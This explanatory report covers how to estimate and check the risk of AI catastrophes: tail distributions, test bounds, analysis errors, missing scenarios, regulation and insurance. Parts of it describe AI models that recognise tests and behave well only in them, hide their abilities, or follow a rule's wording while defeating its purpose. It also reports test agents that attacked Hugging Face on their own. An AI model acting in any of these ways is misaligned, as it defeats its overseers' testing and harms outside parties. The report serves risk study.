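The developer also chose the shape of each distribution. Ferson and Akçakaya, in *When input distributions are unknown*, point out that analysts often have to assume a shape because they have too little data to establish one. The choice can matter even for routine pollution. In an example from an appendix to EPA's Superfund guidance, *RAGS Volume 3 Part A* (2001), an analyst finds that using a beta distribution instead of a lognormal one for how much people swallow changes the 95th percentile of the risk.

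For catastrophes, the most important choice is usually the shape of the consequence. Suppose that the developer keeps the same median of 1,000 deaths and the same 95th percentile of 10,000, but replaces the lognormal distribution with a power law, in which the chance of extreme values falls much more slowly:

$$P(\text{deaths} > x) = \frac{500}{x} \quad \text{for } x \geq 500$$

An expert who gave only a median and a 95th percentile would have no reason to prefer the power law or the lognormal distribution. But the chance that a successful attack kills more than a million people is 1 in 2,000 under the power law and about 1 in 2.5 million under the lognormal.

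With the other three inputs unchanged and independent, the median of the result rises only from 0.1 to 0.13 deaths a year, and the 95th percentile from 10 to 11. The mean, however, becomes infinite. Each tenfold increase in the death toll is ten times less likely, so each adds the same amount to the mean, and the death toll has no upper limit. In a simulation, the mean would keep jumping upwards whenever the computer drew a new extreme value, however long it ran.

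An attack can't kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite. But the developer has to choose a ceiling, and the mean depends on that choice. The next table gives the mean deaths a year for three ceilings. The last column uses an even heavier tail, with the same median of 1,000 deaths per success but a 95th percentile of 100,000.

| Most deaths possible in one attack | Lognormal | Power law, 95th percentile of 10,000 | Power law, 95th percentile of 100,000 |
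|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.9 | 8 | 58 |
| 100 million | 4.9 | 12 | 580 |
| 8 billion | 4.9 | 16 | 5,200 |

With the lognormal distribution, the ceiling makes no visible difference to the mean. In the middle column, the mean doubles between the lowest ceiling and the highest, so it still gives a rough idea of the risk. In the last column, it rises 90-fold, so it mostly reflects how large the developer thinks an attack could be. The developer probably knows less about that than about anything else in the calculation.

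We could rarely tell from past attacks which column is right. Under the first power law, there is a 99% chance that none of 20 successful attacks would kill more than a million people. Yet with a ceiling of 8 billion, attacks that large account for more than half of the mean. For a related reason, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that estimates based on average losses, like its own, probably understate the total risk if a few attacks do most of the damage.

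When the tail is this heavy, the developer can instead publish the chance of exceeding a stated level of harm. Under the first power law, the chance that this kind of attack kills more than a million people in a given year is about 1 in 1.1 million, whether deaths are capped at 100 million or 8 billion. That figure still depends on the shape of the distribution, and the lognormal would make it more than 1,000 times smaller.

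## Whether estimates for unprecedented events can be checked

If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million per year, people would wait a million years on average to see one. A developer that publishes such a figure and the people who read it need another way to check it. The most direct way is to test the AI model many times and count how often it does something dangerous.

### Tests without a failure

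Suppose a model has the same small probability $p$ of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. To support a claim of 1 in a million, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if the model fails one. The developer can run that many short conversations fairly cheaply. But if each trial is a day's work by an AI agent on a copy of a company's network, 3 million trials would take more than eight years, even with 1,000 running at once.

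A claim about a whole year is even harder to check. If people have a billion conversations a year with a model, a failure rate of 1 in a million per conversation means 1,000 failures a year. To show by testing alone that the chance of any failure in a year is below 1 in a million, the developer would have to test about three million years' worth of use.

Aircraft designers had this problem long before AI developers did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Engineers would need about 340,000 years of testing without a failure to support that figure. Even so, the requirement is reasonable, because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30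 years. Officially, the requirement didn't cover software faults.

Finding and fixing faults also gets slower as software improves. In one command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and failures from the remaining faults can be extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

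A fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers can't assume that a program's earlier record applies to the repaired version. AI developers have the same problem when they retrain a model that has failed a test. If the retraining might have changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, the count of successful trials should, strictly speaking, restart at zero.

By the time Littlewood and Strigini published *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt was now whether the simulations would match real conditions and detect every failure. Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect oppose assigning any probabilities to software faults, because they think it tempts people to delude themselves. The two defend such calculations because they can show how little reason there is for confidence in a system.

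Below the upper bound, any estimate depends on what the developer believed before the tests. Suppose a model passes 1,000 trials. A developer that began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would put the chance of failure in the next trial at about 1 in 1,000. A second developer that began 50% sure the model could never fail, and otherwise agreed with the first, would put it at about 1 in a million. Both can report a full probability distribution, but the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the second developer's initial confidence. The bound of 3 in 1,000 doesn't depend on that confidence. Starting with a 50% chance that a system can never fail might be reasonable for a short program that someone can prove correct, but few people would do so for a large AI model.

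### Tests that a model recognises

These calculations assume that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability varies considerably from one user to another, and that engineers can't calculate its reliability in one setting from tests in another. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve the problem of a model recognising when it is being tested. If a model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 30,000 of 3 million trials without a failure are evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the trials put no limit on that rate.

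A developer probably doesn't know how many of its tests the model recognises as tests, and the share may well be highest for tests of catastrophic actions. The developer can copy an ordinary programming task exactly, but it can't safely give a model a real opportunity to shut down a power grid, so it has to build an imitation, which the model may recognise. Tests can also overstate the risk, if a model treats a test as a game and does things it wouldn't do to real systems.

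If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a pass-or-fail test may show only that it passes when it does. A probability distribution can include the chance that the model recognised the test, but the developer would have to estimate that chance by judgement, and it could easily affect the estimate more than everything the tests measured. Monitoring the model in real use avoids the need to imitate that use in a test, but any failures it finds will have happened in real use.

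### Errors in the analysis

A developer that can't run enough tests can break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, as reactor engineers do. The answer then depends on whether the analysis is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a risk report gives only the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

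$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound, and that in this case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then

$$0.000001 \times 0.99 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000011$$

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. The table keeps the reader's two assumptions and changes only the figure in the report.

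| Risk in the report | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 in a million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 11 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 10 in a million |

The correction doesn't matter when the report puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, but it accounts for almost all of the risk when the report puts it at 1 in a billion. The overall risk stays above 10 in a million, however small the developer's own figure is, unless readers also become more confident in the analysis.

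A 1% chance of a serious mistake is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in around 88% of them, which matters for AI risk assessment because Wisakanto and colleagues' first tool was a spreadsheet.

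An analysis can go wrong in its arithmetic, in its model of the situation, or in the theory behind the model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant physics but left an important reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin estimated from the rate at which the Earth loses heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

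A case from particle physics is closer to a modern risk report. Before the RHIC accelerator opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

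The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody could be alive to observe an Earth that had not survived. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than 1 in a trillion per year, so the mistake was harmless, but the physicists had not known that when they switched the machine on. For a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance of disaster below 1 in $10^{40}$, which is smaller than almost any doubt about the theory.

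The objection that a flawed analysis could just as well have overstated the risk is often right, but it is weak when the stated risk is 1 in a billion, because the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be far higher. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to do this, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause the disaster. AI developers can't give that reply, because their own reports describe plausible routes to catastrophe.

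The weakest part of the method is the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that this is usually even harder to estimate than the chance of a mistake. Forecasters disagree widely about AI catastrophe, so one reader might use 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10. Using 1 in 10 would raise the overall risk in the example from 11 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate may be unreliable than for producing an accurate one.

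### What caution and distributions leave out

Cautious inputs offer limited protection against omissions from a model. The Castle Bravo designers could have assumed the worst about every reaction they modeled and still have missed the one they left out.

A distribution doesn't solve the problem either, because every draw in a Monte Carlo simulation uses the same model. Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study found its published error ranges far too narrow. A developer can include the chance that its model is wrong, but almost none of the effect will show if it publishes only the 95th percentile. In the earlier example with four independent inputs, the mean was 5 deaths a year and the 95th percentile was 10. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 5,000 deaths a year. The mean rises elevenfold to 55, but the 95th percentile rises only to about 13, because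 the 5,000-death case lies above it.

A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each has an independent 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. In the example with a reported risk of 1 in a million, the second argument lowers the overall risk from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

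AI developers would find it harder to make their arguments independent. For example, low scores on dangerous tasks and clean monitoring logs could both be misleading if the model is hiding its abilities. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to demonstrate a risk, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other's work.

### Scenarios missing from the list

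An analysis can also be correct about every scenario it includes and still be wrong about the total risk. This was one of the main concerns at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Their paper combines the discussion with literature reviews and their own later analysis. It covers misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some forms of loss of control. The paper describes areas of agreement and disagreement but doesn't report vote counts. Its findings are informed opinions about the methods, not tests of them.

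Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the total risk, because analysts can model only a small selection of scenarios. If ten scenarios are correctly estimated to have a combined risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the total risk is at least that high. A lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds useful for finding the most important pathways and comparing safeguards. They also report that nobody has an objective test of whether a list of scenarios is long enough, even in cybersecurity.

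For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face, though no criminal had asked them to. The nine cybercrime models by Murray and colleagues, published in 2025, all start with the number of human attackers and multiply it by the attempts each one makes. That formula doesn't cover an attack that AI agents begin during a test. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticize older cybersecurity frameworks for not treating AI systems as attackers in their own right.

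Researchers had foreseen this kind of event in general terms. They had long discussed AI models acting outside their instructions, and assessors using Wisakanto and colleagues' method consider what a system could do with access to other people's computers. But a general category doesn't give assessors a specific initiating event with a frequency and a set of safeguards. The harm also began during a test, which developers usually think of as a source of evidence about risk.

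Wider distributions for the number of criminals or their chance of success would not have covered the attack. A cautious total might have been high enough by luck, but it would not have shown that the barriers around the test needed strengthening. A rule that no test system may reach the internet could have covered the attack without a probability, provided someone had checked that the barriers worked.

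### Dark speculation

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those nobody has imagined. It proposes a method for moving events from the third group to the second before they happen. The method also guards against the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst possible, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

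In each round, an agency writes a new, detailed story of one catastrophe and sends it to a separate group of underwriters, people who estimate risks for insurers. They estimate the catastrophe's probability and the losses it would cause. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for events that have happened. The agency then combines the two sets of estimates and publishes the story with the new total.

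The proposal is modeled on an exercise that the US government already requires of insurers. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, and even specifies the wind direction. Insurers then estimate the cost of property damage, lost business and workers' injuries. The exercise doesn't focus on how likely the bomb is, whereas Carpenter and colleagues are asking underwriters to estimate likelihood, which is considerably harder.

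They want detailed stories because each one should include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster. But a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Keeping the writers apart from the underwriters is supposed to help, because people who didn't invent a story can be more sceptical about it. The underwriters must also decide how many similar events the story represents. A radioactive bomb exploding on a particular street corner at a particular hour is almost impossible, but one exploding somewhere in a large city is much more likely.

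Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst loses by skipping the exercise. If the imagined events happen $\lambda$ times a year and cause an average loss of $\xi$, an analyst who would have thought of only a fraction $\pi$ of them anyway understates the yearly loss by

$$(1 - \pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

With 0.01 events a year, 1,000 deaths in each and a $\pi$ of 30%, the analyst misses 7 of the 10 expected deaths a year. This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the underwriters' estimates of losses. But if underwriters consistently exaggerate unfamiliar dangers, each new story makes the total less accurate, and no event has occurred that could reveal the error.

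The total also rises with each story, so it partly reflects how many the agency has had time to write. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the estimate leaves out events nobody has imagined, and they warn that people who have speculated a lot may underestimate what remains. Publishing the stories may also help criminals, or an AI system that could then choose a harmful action nobody is watching for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

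Two teams listing scenarios separately could give a rough idea of how many are missing. Suppose one lists 40, the other lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is 60, and the two teams together missed 10. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the scenarios that are hardest to imagine. The method also doesn't measure how likely or deadly the missing scenarios are.

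### Near misses

Regulators can learn more from each near miss. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a failure that occurred at a plant, treats it as certain in the plant's event trees, and calculates how likely core damage was given that failure.

Suppose inspectors at the invented reactor described earlier find that a mechanic's mistake had disabled both high-pressure pumps for a month. A pipe breaks once in 100 years, so the chance of a break in that month was 1 in 1,200. The low-pressure pumps would then have failed one time in ten, so the chance of a melted core was 1 in 12,000. In an ordinary month, the chance of a melted core from a pipe break is about 1 in 6 million. The regulator now has evidence about how often mechanics make this mistake, even though there was no accident. If it finds many such cases, the original analysis was probably too optimistic.

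An analyst could treat the attack on Hugging Face in the same way, by taking the agents' behaviour as given and estimating how likely it was to lead to deaths. Suppose AI agents attack outsiders three times a year and each attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing many people. The risk is then about 3 in 10,000 a year. The attack rate comes from a record, so only the chance that an attack kills many people has to come from judgement. That judgement is still difficult because, unlike a reactor analyst who knows which pumps were still working, an AI analyst has no agreed list of the barriers between an escaped agent and a mass-casualty disaster.

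The method also depends on honest reports. Jackson and colleagues found that near misses involving AI are not well documented, and workshop participants feared that a company might suffer legally or commercially if it disclosed a danger before fixing it. They suggested legal protection for those who report in good faith. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to share data directly with regulators.

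### Back-testing and partial checks

Analysts can back-test a model by comparing its predictions with events that have already happened. Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but there is no record of AI catastrophes. Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters instead. If a model predicts 10 minor incidents a year and 25 occur, the model or the count is almost certainly wrong, because a true average of 10 would produce 25 or more only about once in 21,000 years. This check is a reason to prefer distributions that cover small harms as well as large ones, since a single figure for the chance of a catastrophe predicts nothing that anyone is likely to observe.

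Accurate estimates for small incidents are little evidence of accuracy for the largest attacks, for which the lognormal distribution and the power law in the earlier example gave very different estimates. Workshop participants also noted that records of attacks often omit whether the attackers used AI. As AI spreads, analysts will also find it harder to observe attacks without it, which they need as a baseline for measuring uplift.

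Analysts can check some steps of a risk model even if they can't check the whole model. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing the results of controlled experiments on novice hackers, with and without AI, to the model's estimate for the step they test before adding those results to the model. If experts expected the AI to double the novices' success and it made no difference, their other estimates deserve less trust too. Developers can also record the evidence behind each assumption and revise the model when an assumption fails, without waiting for the next scheduled report.

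### Sensitivity analysis and competing models

Sensitivity analysis shows which uncertain inputs matter. The analyst changes one input at a time, or several together, and recalculates the result. If the number of attackers could be ten times higher without changing a decision, the analyst doesn't need a precise estimate of it. But a point estimate gives false assurance if a small change in the chance of detection would reverse the decision. Jackson and colleagues warn that risk models with poor data may be very unstable. A stable result, however, is evidence only that the model is consistent, because a model that leaves out attacks by AI agents can also be stable.

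Workshop participants largely agreed that the field should have several competing models instead of one official model. If models with different structures give similar estimates, readers have more reason to trust them. If the estimates differ, analysts can look for the assumption responsible. Agreement about priorities may be more useful than agreement about totals. Suppose one model predicts 10 deaths a year and another predicts 1,000, but in both models better monitoring prevents more deaths than stricter refusals. A developer with money for only one safeguard can choose monitoring without knowing which total is right, though it still can't say whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

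Jackson and colleagues compare this approach to weather forecasting, where analysts average several models and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Forecasters can work out the weights because they soon see whether each prediction was right. For an AI catastrophe, the weights would have to come from judgement or from records of smaller incidents. If all the models start with human attackers, they would also leave out attacks that begin any other way, so agreement between them would not be evidence that such attacks are unlikely.

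## Which decisions need which kind of figure

Touzet and colleagues compared regulation in nuclear power, aviation, finance, submarines and cybersecurity, and found that all five combine probabilities with pass-or-fail tests. They argue that rules for advanced AI should do the same, with pass-or-fail guarantees against events that society can't accept and probabilistic analysis for the rest.

### How five sectors combine the methods

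| Sector | Pass-or-fail element | Probabilistic element |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Design-basis accidents | Frequency of core damage and radioactive releases |
| Aviation | Safe climb after an engine failure at take-off | Ratings of how likely and severe each hazard is |
| Finance | Stress tests | Estimated chance of losses above a given size |
| Submarines | SUBSAFE certification | Likelihood of fires from new types of battery |
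| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for software flaws | Expected losses in dollars |

Aviation began with fixed design rules and added probabilities later. Following the rules had not prevented accidents in which people, procedures and equipment interacted badly, so from the late 1990s the industry moved towards having companies look for hazards themselves and rate their likelihood and severity. This approach became an international standard in 2013, but aircraft must still pass the engine-failure test.

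Banks rely more on probabilities. A common measure is value at risk. If a bank's one-day value at risk is $1 million at the 95% level, it expects to lose more than that on one day in 20. The figure doesn't show whether the average loss on those days is $1.2 million or $50 million.

Regulators therefore also run stress tests, which use a fixed scenario such as a severe recession. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and would lose $6 billion in the recession, but the regulator requires it to have at least $5 billion left. The bank fails the test, even if its own analysts think such a recession is very unlikely. The test protects the public if the analysts are too optimistic about that recession, but a bank can pass and still be unprepared for a different crisis.

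Cybersecurity fits the comparison least well. Its severity scores measure how serious a software flaw is and mostly leave out how likely anyone is to exploit it. Scoring every flaw in a company's network doesn't guarantee that its data is safe. This weakens the argument from other industries, because cybersecurity resembles AI more closely than the other four do, in that attackers adapt to defences and companies often hide what went wrong. The comparison is stronger evidence that regulators demand guarantees where engineers can provide them than that every dangerous industry has guarantees.

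In the submarine example, engineers estimated the likelihood of fires from lithium-ion batteries because the technology was too new to have a record of verified evidence. They used the estimates to improve the design rather than to certify it.

### When nobody can offer a guarantee

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms from AI would be so severe that their probability has to be zero. Neither of aviation's standards achieves this. The pass-or-fail aircraft test takes probability out of the decision, but some risk remains because an aircraft can lose more than one engine. The numerical limit allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

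They concede the larger difficulty that current AI systems offer few hard guarantees. A general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody can list every accident it should withstand. A model may also get around a safety rule, for example by following its wording while defeating its purpose. And nobody can test a real loss of control directly.

They also suspect that guarantees will become necessary at about the level of model ability where probabilistic estimates become less useful. By then, models may get nearly perfect scores on the available benchmarks or routinely hide their abilities. If so, both halves of the combined approach would be weakest for the most dangerous models.

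Suppose a regulator required proof that a model can't help anyone make a pandemic virus. If no developer of a highly capable general-purpose model could provide it, the rule would in effect ban such models until research made the proof possible. That may be a reasonable policy for the worst harms, but the regulator should adopt it openly. If the regulator instead accepted 500 failed attempts by testers to get such help as a "guarantee", it would be relying on an unstated probability. Even if the attempts were independent and resembled real attacks, 500 failures would show only that the chance of success is probably below 0.6% per attempt.

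For now, a regulator could more realistically demand guarantees about the equipment around a model, such as its internet connection, than about the model. Decisions about the model will mostly have to rely on estimates, and Jackson and colleagues point out that an estimate good enough for one decision may be inadequate for another.

### Enforcing a limit

A regulator that enforces a risk threshold needs an upper bound. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a thousand deaths. A developer's best estimate is 1 in 50,000, but the developer can only be confident that the risk is below 1 in 2,000. If the developer has to show that its model is safe enough, it has failed, because this upper bound is five times the limit, even though the best estimate is a fifth of it.

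If the regulator instead has to show that the model is too dangerous, it needs a lower bound above the limit, and it doesn't have one. The model would therefore stay on sale, although the same evidence would keep it off the market under the other rule. The regulator also has to say how cautious the upper bound should be, because several cautious assumptions combined can raise it a hundredfold.

Many industries set two limits on risk. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under the usual approach, a company whose risk lies between the two must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. An estimate of AI risk that could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction would have a range as wide as the gap between these limits.

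In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) made an early case for applying such limits to AI. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because a risk threshold refers directly to harm. Setting one in advance also prevents a company from estimating its risk first and then declaring that level acceptable. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to determine whether a company should release a model. They recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them.

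Suppose a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. It estimates the risk from models that can help with increasingly difficult laboratory tasks.

| Hardest tasks the model can help with | Estimated risk per year | If the estimates are ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Medium | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
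| Hard | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |

The company could require stronger safeguards as soon as a model can help with hard tasks. Its staff can then test each new model on those tasks, which is much easier than estimating the risk again. However, the test relies on the original risk estimates. If those are ten times too low, models that can help only with medium tasks are already above the limit, and the company will release them without the stronger safeguards.

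For this reason, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. They suggested that a company could also use its estimates more directly. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not automatically have to stop the release.

Limits in other industries vary too widely to show what the limit for AI should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Regulators often copy one another's limits, but Koessler and colleagues doubt this will work for AI, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry.

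Several proposals since 2024 would give risk estimates a larger role. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and a regulator compares it with a preset limit before allowing the model's release. Under the proposal to set thresholds with Bayesian networks, crossing a threshold could trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign wants clear limits on risks that nobody should be allowed to take.

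Companies have mostly published capability thresholds. Jackson and colleagues still find no agreed method for estimating the risks, so the caution of 2024 remains justified.

### Ranking safeguards

A developer choosing between safeguards often needs only rough estimates of relative risk. Suppose better monitoring would halve the risk of sabotage by an AI model, and a stricter filter would remove a fifth of the risk of biological attacks. The two safeguards cost the same, and the developer can afford only one. The filter prevents more harm if the biological risk is more than 2.5 times the sabotage risk. If experts agree that the biological risk is between 10 and 100 times as large, the developer should choose the filter, even if nobody can say how large either risk is.

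This works only if the estimates include the relevant dangers. A risk model that leaves out attacks by AI agents will show no benefit from a safeguard that prevents them.

### Pricing insurance

An insurer needs to know how often a disaster happens and how much it costs. For unprecedented disasters, the cost may be easier to estimate than the frequency. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government ask insurers to estimate losses from imagined AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism.

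In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. The government specifies the crash's coordinates and how long the cloud service takes to recover. Insurers then estimate the total losses and how much they, their customers and the government would pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and the whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

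An AI disaster might be global or set off further disasters, so its losses could be much harder to estimate. The proposal's best answer is that many of the losses would resemble losses from other causes. A hospital that loses its computer systems for a week has much the same costs whether a person or an AI model planned the attack. Emergency planners could use estimates of these costs without knowing how likely an attack is.

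However, the estimates don't include a frequency, so they aren't enough to set a price. In one scenario involving an attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion. The average loss is about $240 million a year if such an attack happens once in 1,000 years, but only about $2.4 million a year if it happens once in 100,000 years.

For very rare events, the probability may affect the price of insurance less than one would expect. Suppose an insurer sells $1 billion of cover against an AI catastrophe and has to keep the full amount available. Its investors want an extra 5% a year, or $50 million, for putting that money at risk.

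| Chance of a claim per year | Average payout | Payment to investors | Price before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $50 million | $51 million |
| 1 in 100 | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| 1 in 10 | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |

Whether the probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 changes the price by less than a fifth. So the insurer can offer a price despite knowing little about the probability, but outsiders can't learn much about the probability from the price. If the insurer could use the same money to back many unrelated policies, its capital would cost less per policy and the probability would affect the price more. That is difficult if one AI failure could harm many customers at once.

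Catastrophe bonds are another way to pay for such losses. Investors receive interest and lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes a bond for AI disasters in which each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. Independent assessors could set the surcharges largely by comparing developers with one another, but investors would still need some estimate of the absolute risk to agree on the base rate.

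### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can sign a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must model and estimate "systemic" risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. The AI Act refers to the severity and probability of risks, but neither document requires a numerical probability, so a developer can describe likelihood in words.

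*California SB 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for severity but not for likelihood. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

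Companies might disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident is material. The definition also leaves out some dangers that risk models cover. In the phishing example, the blackout kills 20 people and human criminals direct the attack, so the attack would probably not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, even if it happened every year.

The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. The law therefore relies on capability thresholds and doesn't require a probability.

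New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought some of its main definitions into line with those in California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Another law firm, Davis Polk, says both states require developers to publish frameworks describing their approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers can therefore largely choose their own method, and the act does not appear to require probabilities. The act also lets a new state office make rules, which might eventually be more specific.

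### Choosing assumptions in order to pass

Under any of these methods, a developer that wants to release a model can choose assumptions that make the model look safer. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds strengthen the incentive to do this, because everyone can see which estimate would allow the release.

In the phishing example, the estimate was 0.02 blackouts a year. Suppose the limit is 0.01. The developer could reduce each of the four inputs by a fifth, so that attackers make 40 attempts a year instead of 50, the model helps in 16% of them instead of 20%, and so on. The result is

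$$40 \times 0.16 \times 0.08 \times 0.016 \approx 0.008$$

and the model passes. The developer could probably defend each number, since experts often disagree by more than a fifth.

A developer could also meet a limit by dividing the risk into smaller parts. Suppose the limit for each type of attack is 1 in 10,000 and the risk of biological attacks is 1 in 5,000, which exceeds it. If the developer counts bacteria, viruses and toxins as three types with equal risk, each is at 1 in 15,000 and passes. American regulators of rocket launches avoid this problem with a single limit of 100 in a million for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast combined. They previously had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each.

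Developers can manipulate pass-or-fail tests in a different way, by repeating a test and reporting only a pass. In an earlier example, a model with a real weakness had about a 60% chance of passing a test of 50 attempts. If the developer could run that test up to three times, the chance of getting at least one pass would be 94%.

| Method | A choice that favours the developer | What would help reveal it |
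|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic analysis | Treating related inputs as independent | Results for several levels of correlation |
| Cautious point estimate | Using high values only for inputs that hardly matter | Standard inputs and a sensitivity analysis |
| Pass-or-fail test | Repeating the test until the model passes | A register of every test, with an entry made before it starts |
| Verbal rating | Leaving "low" undefined | A numerical definition published before the assessment |
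| Range | Leaving out the most worried experts | Every expert's estimate, with names removed |

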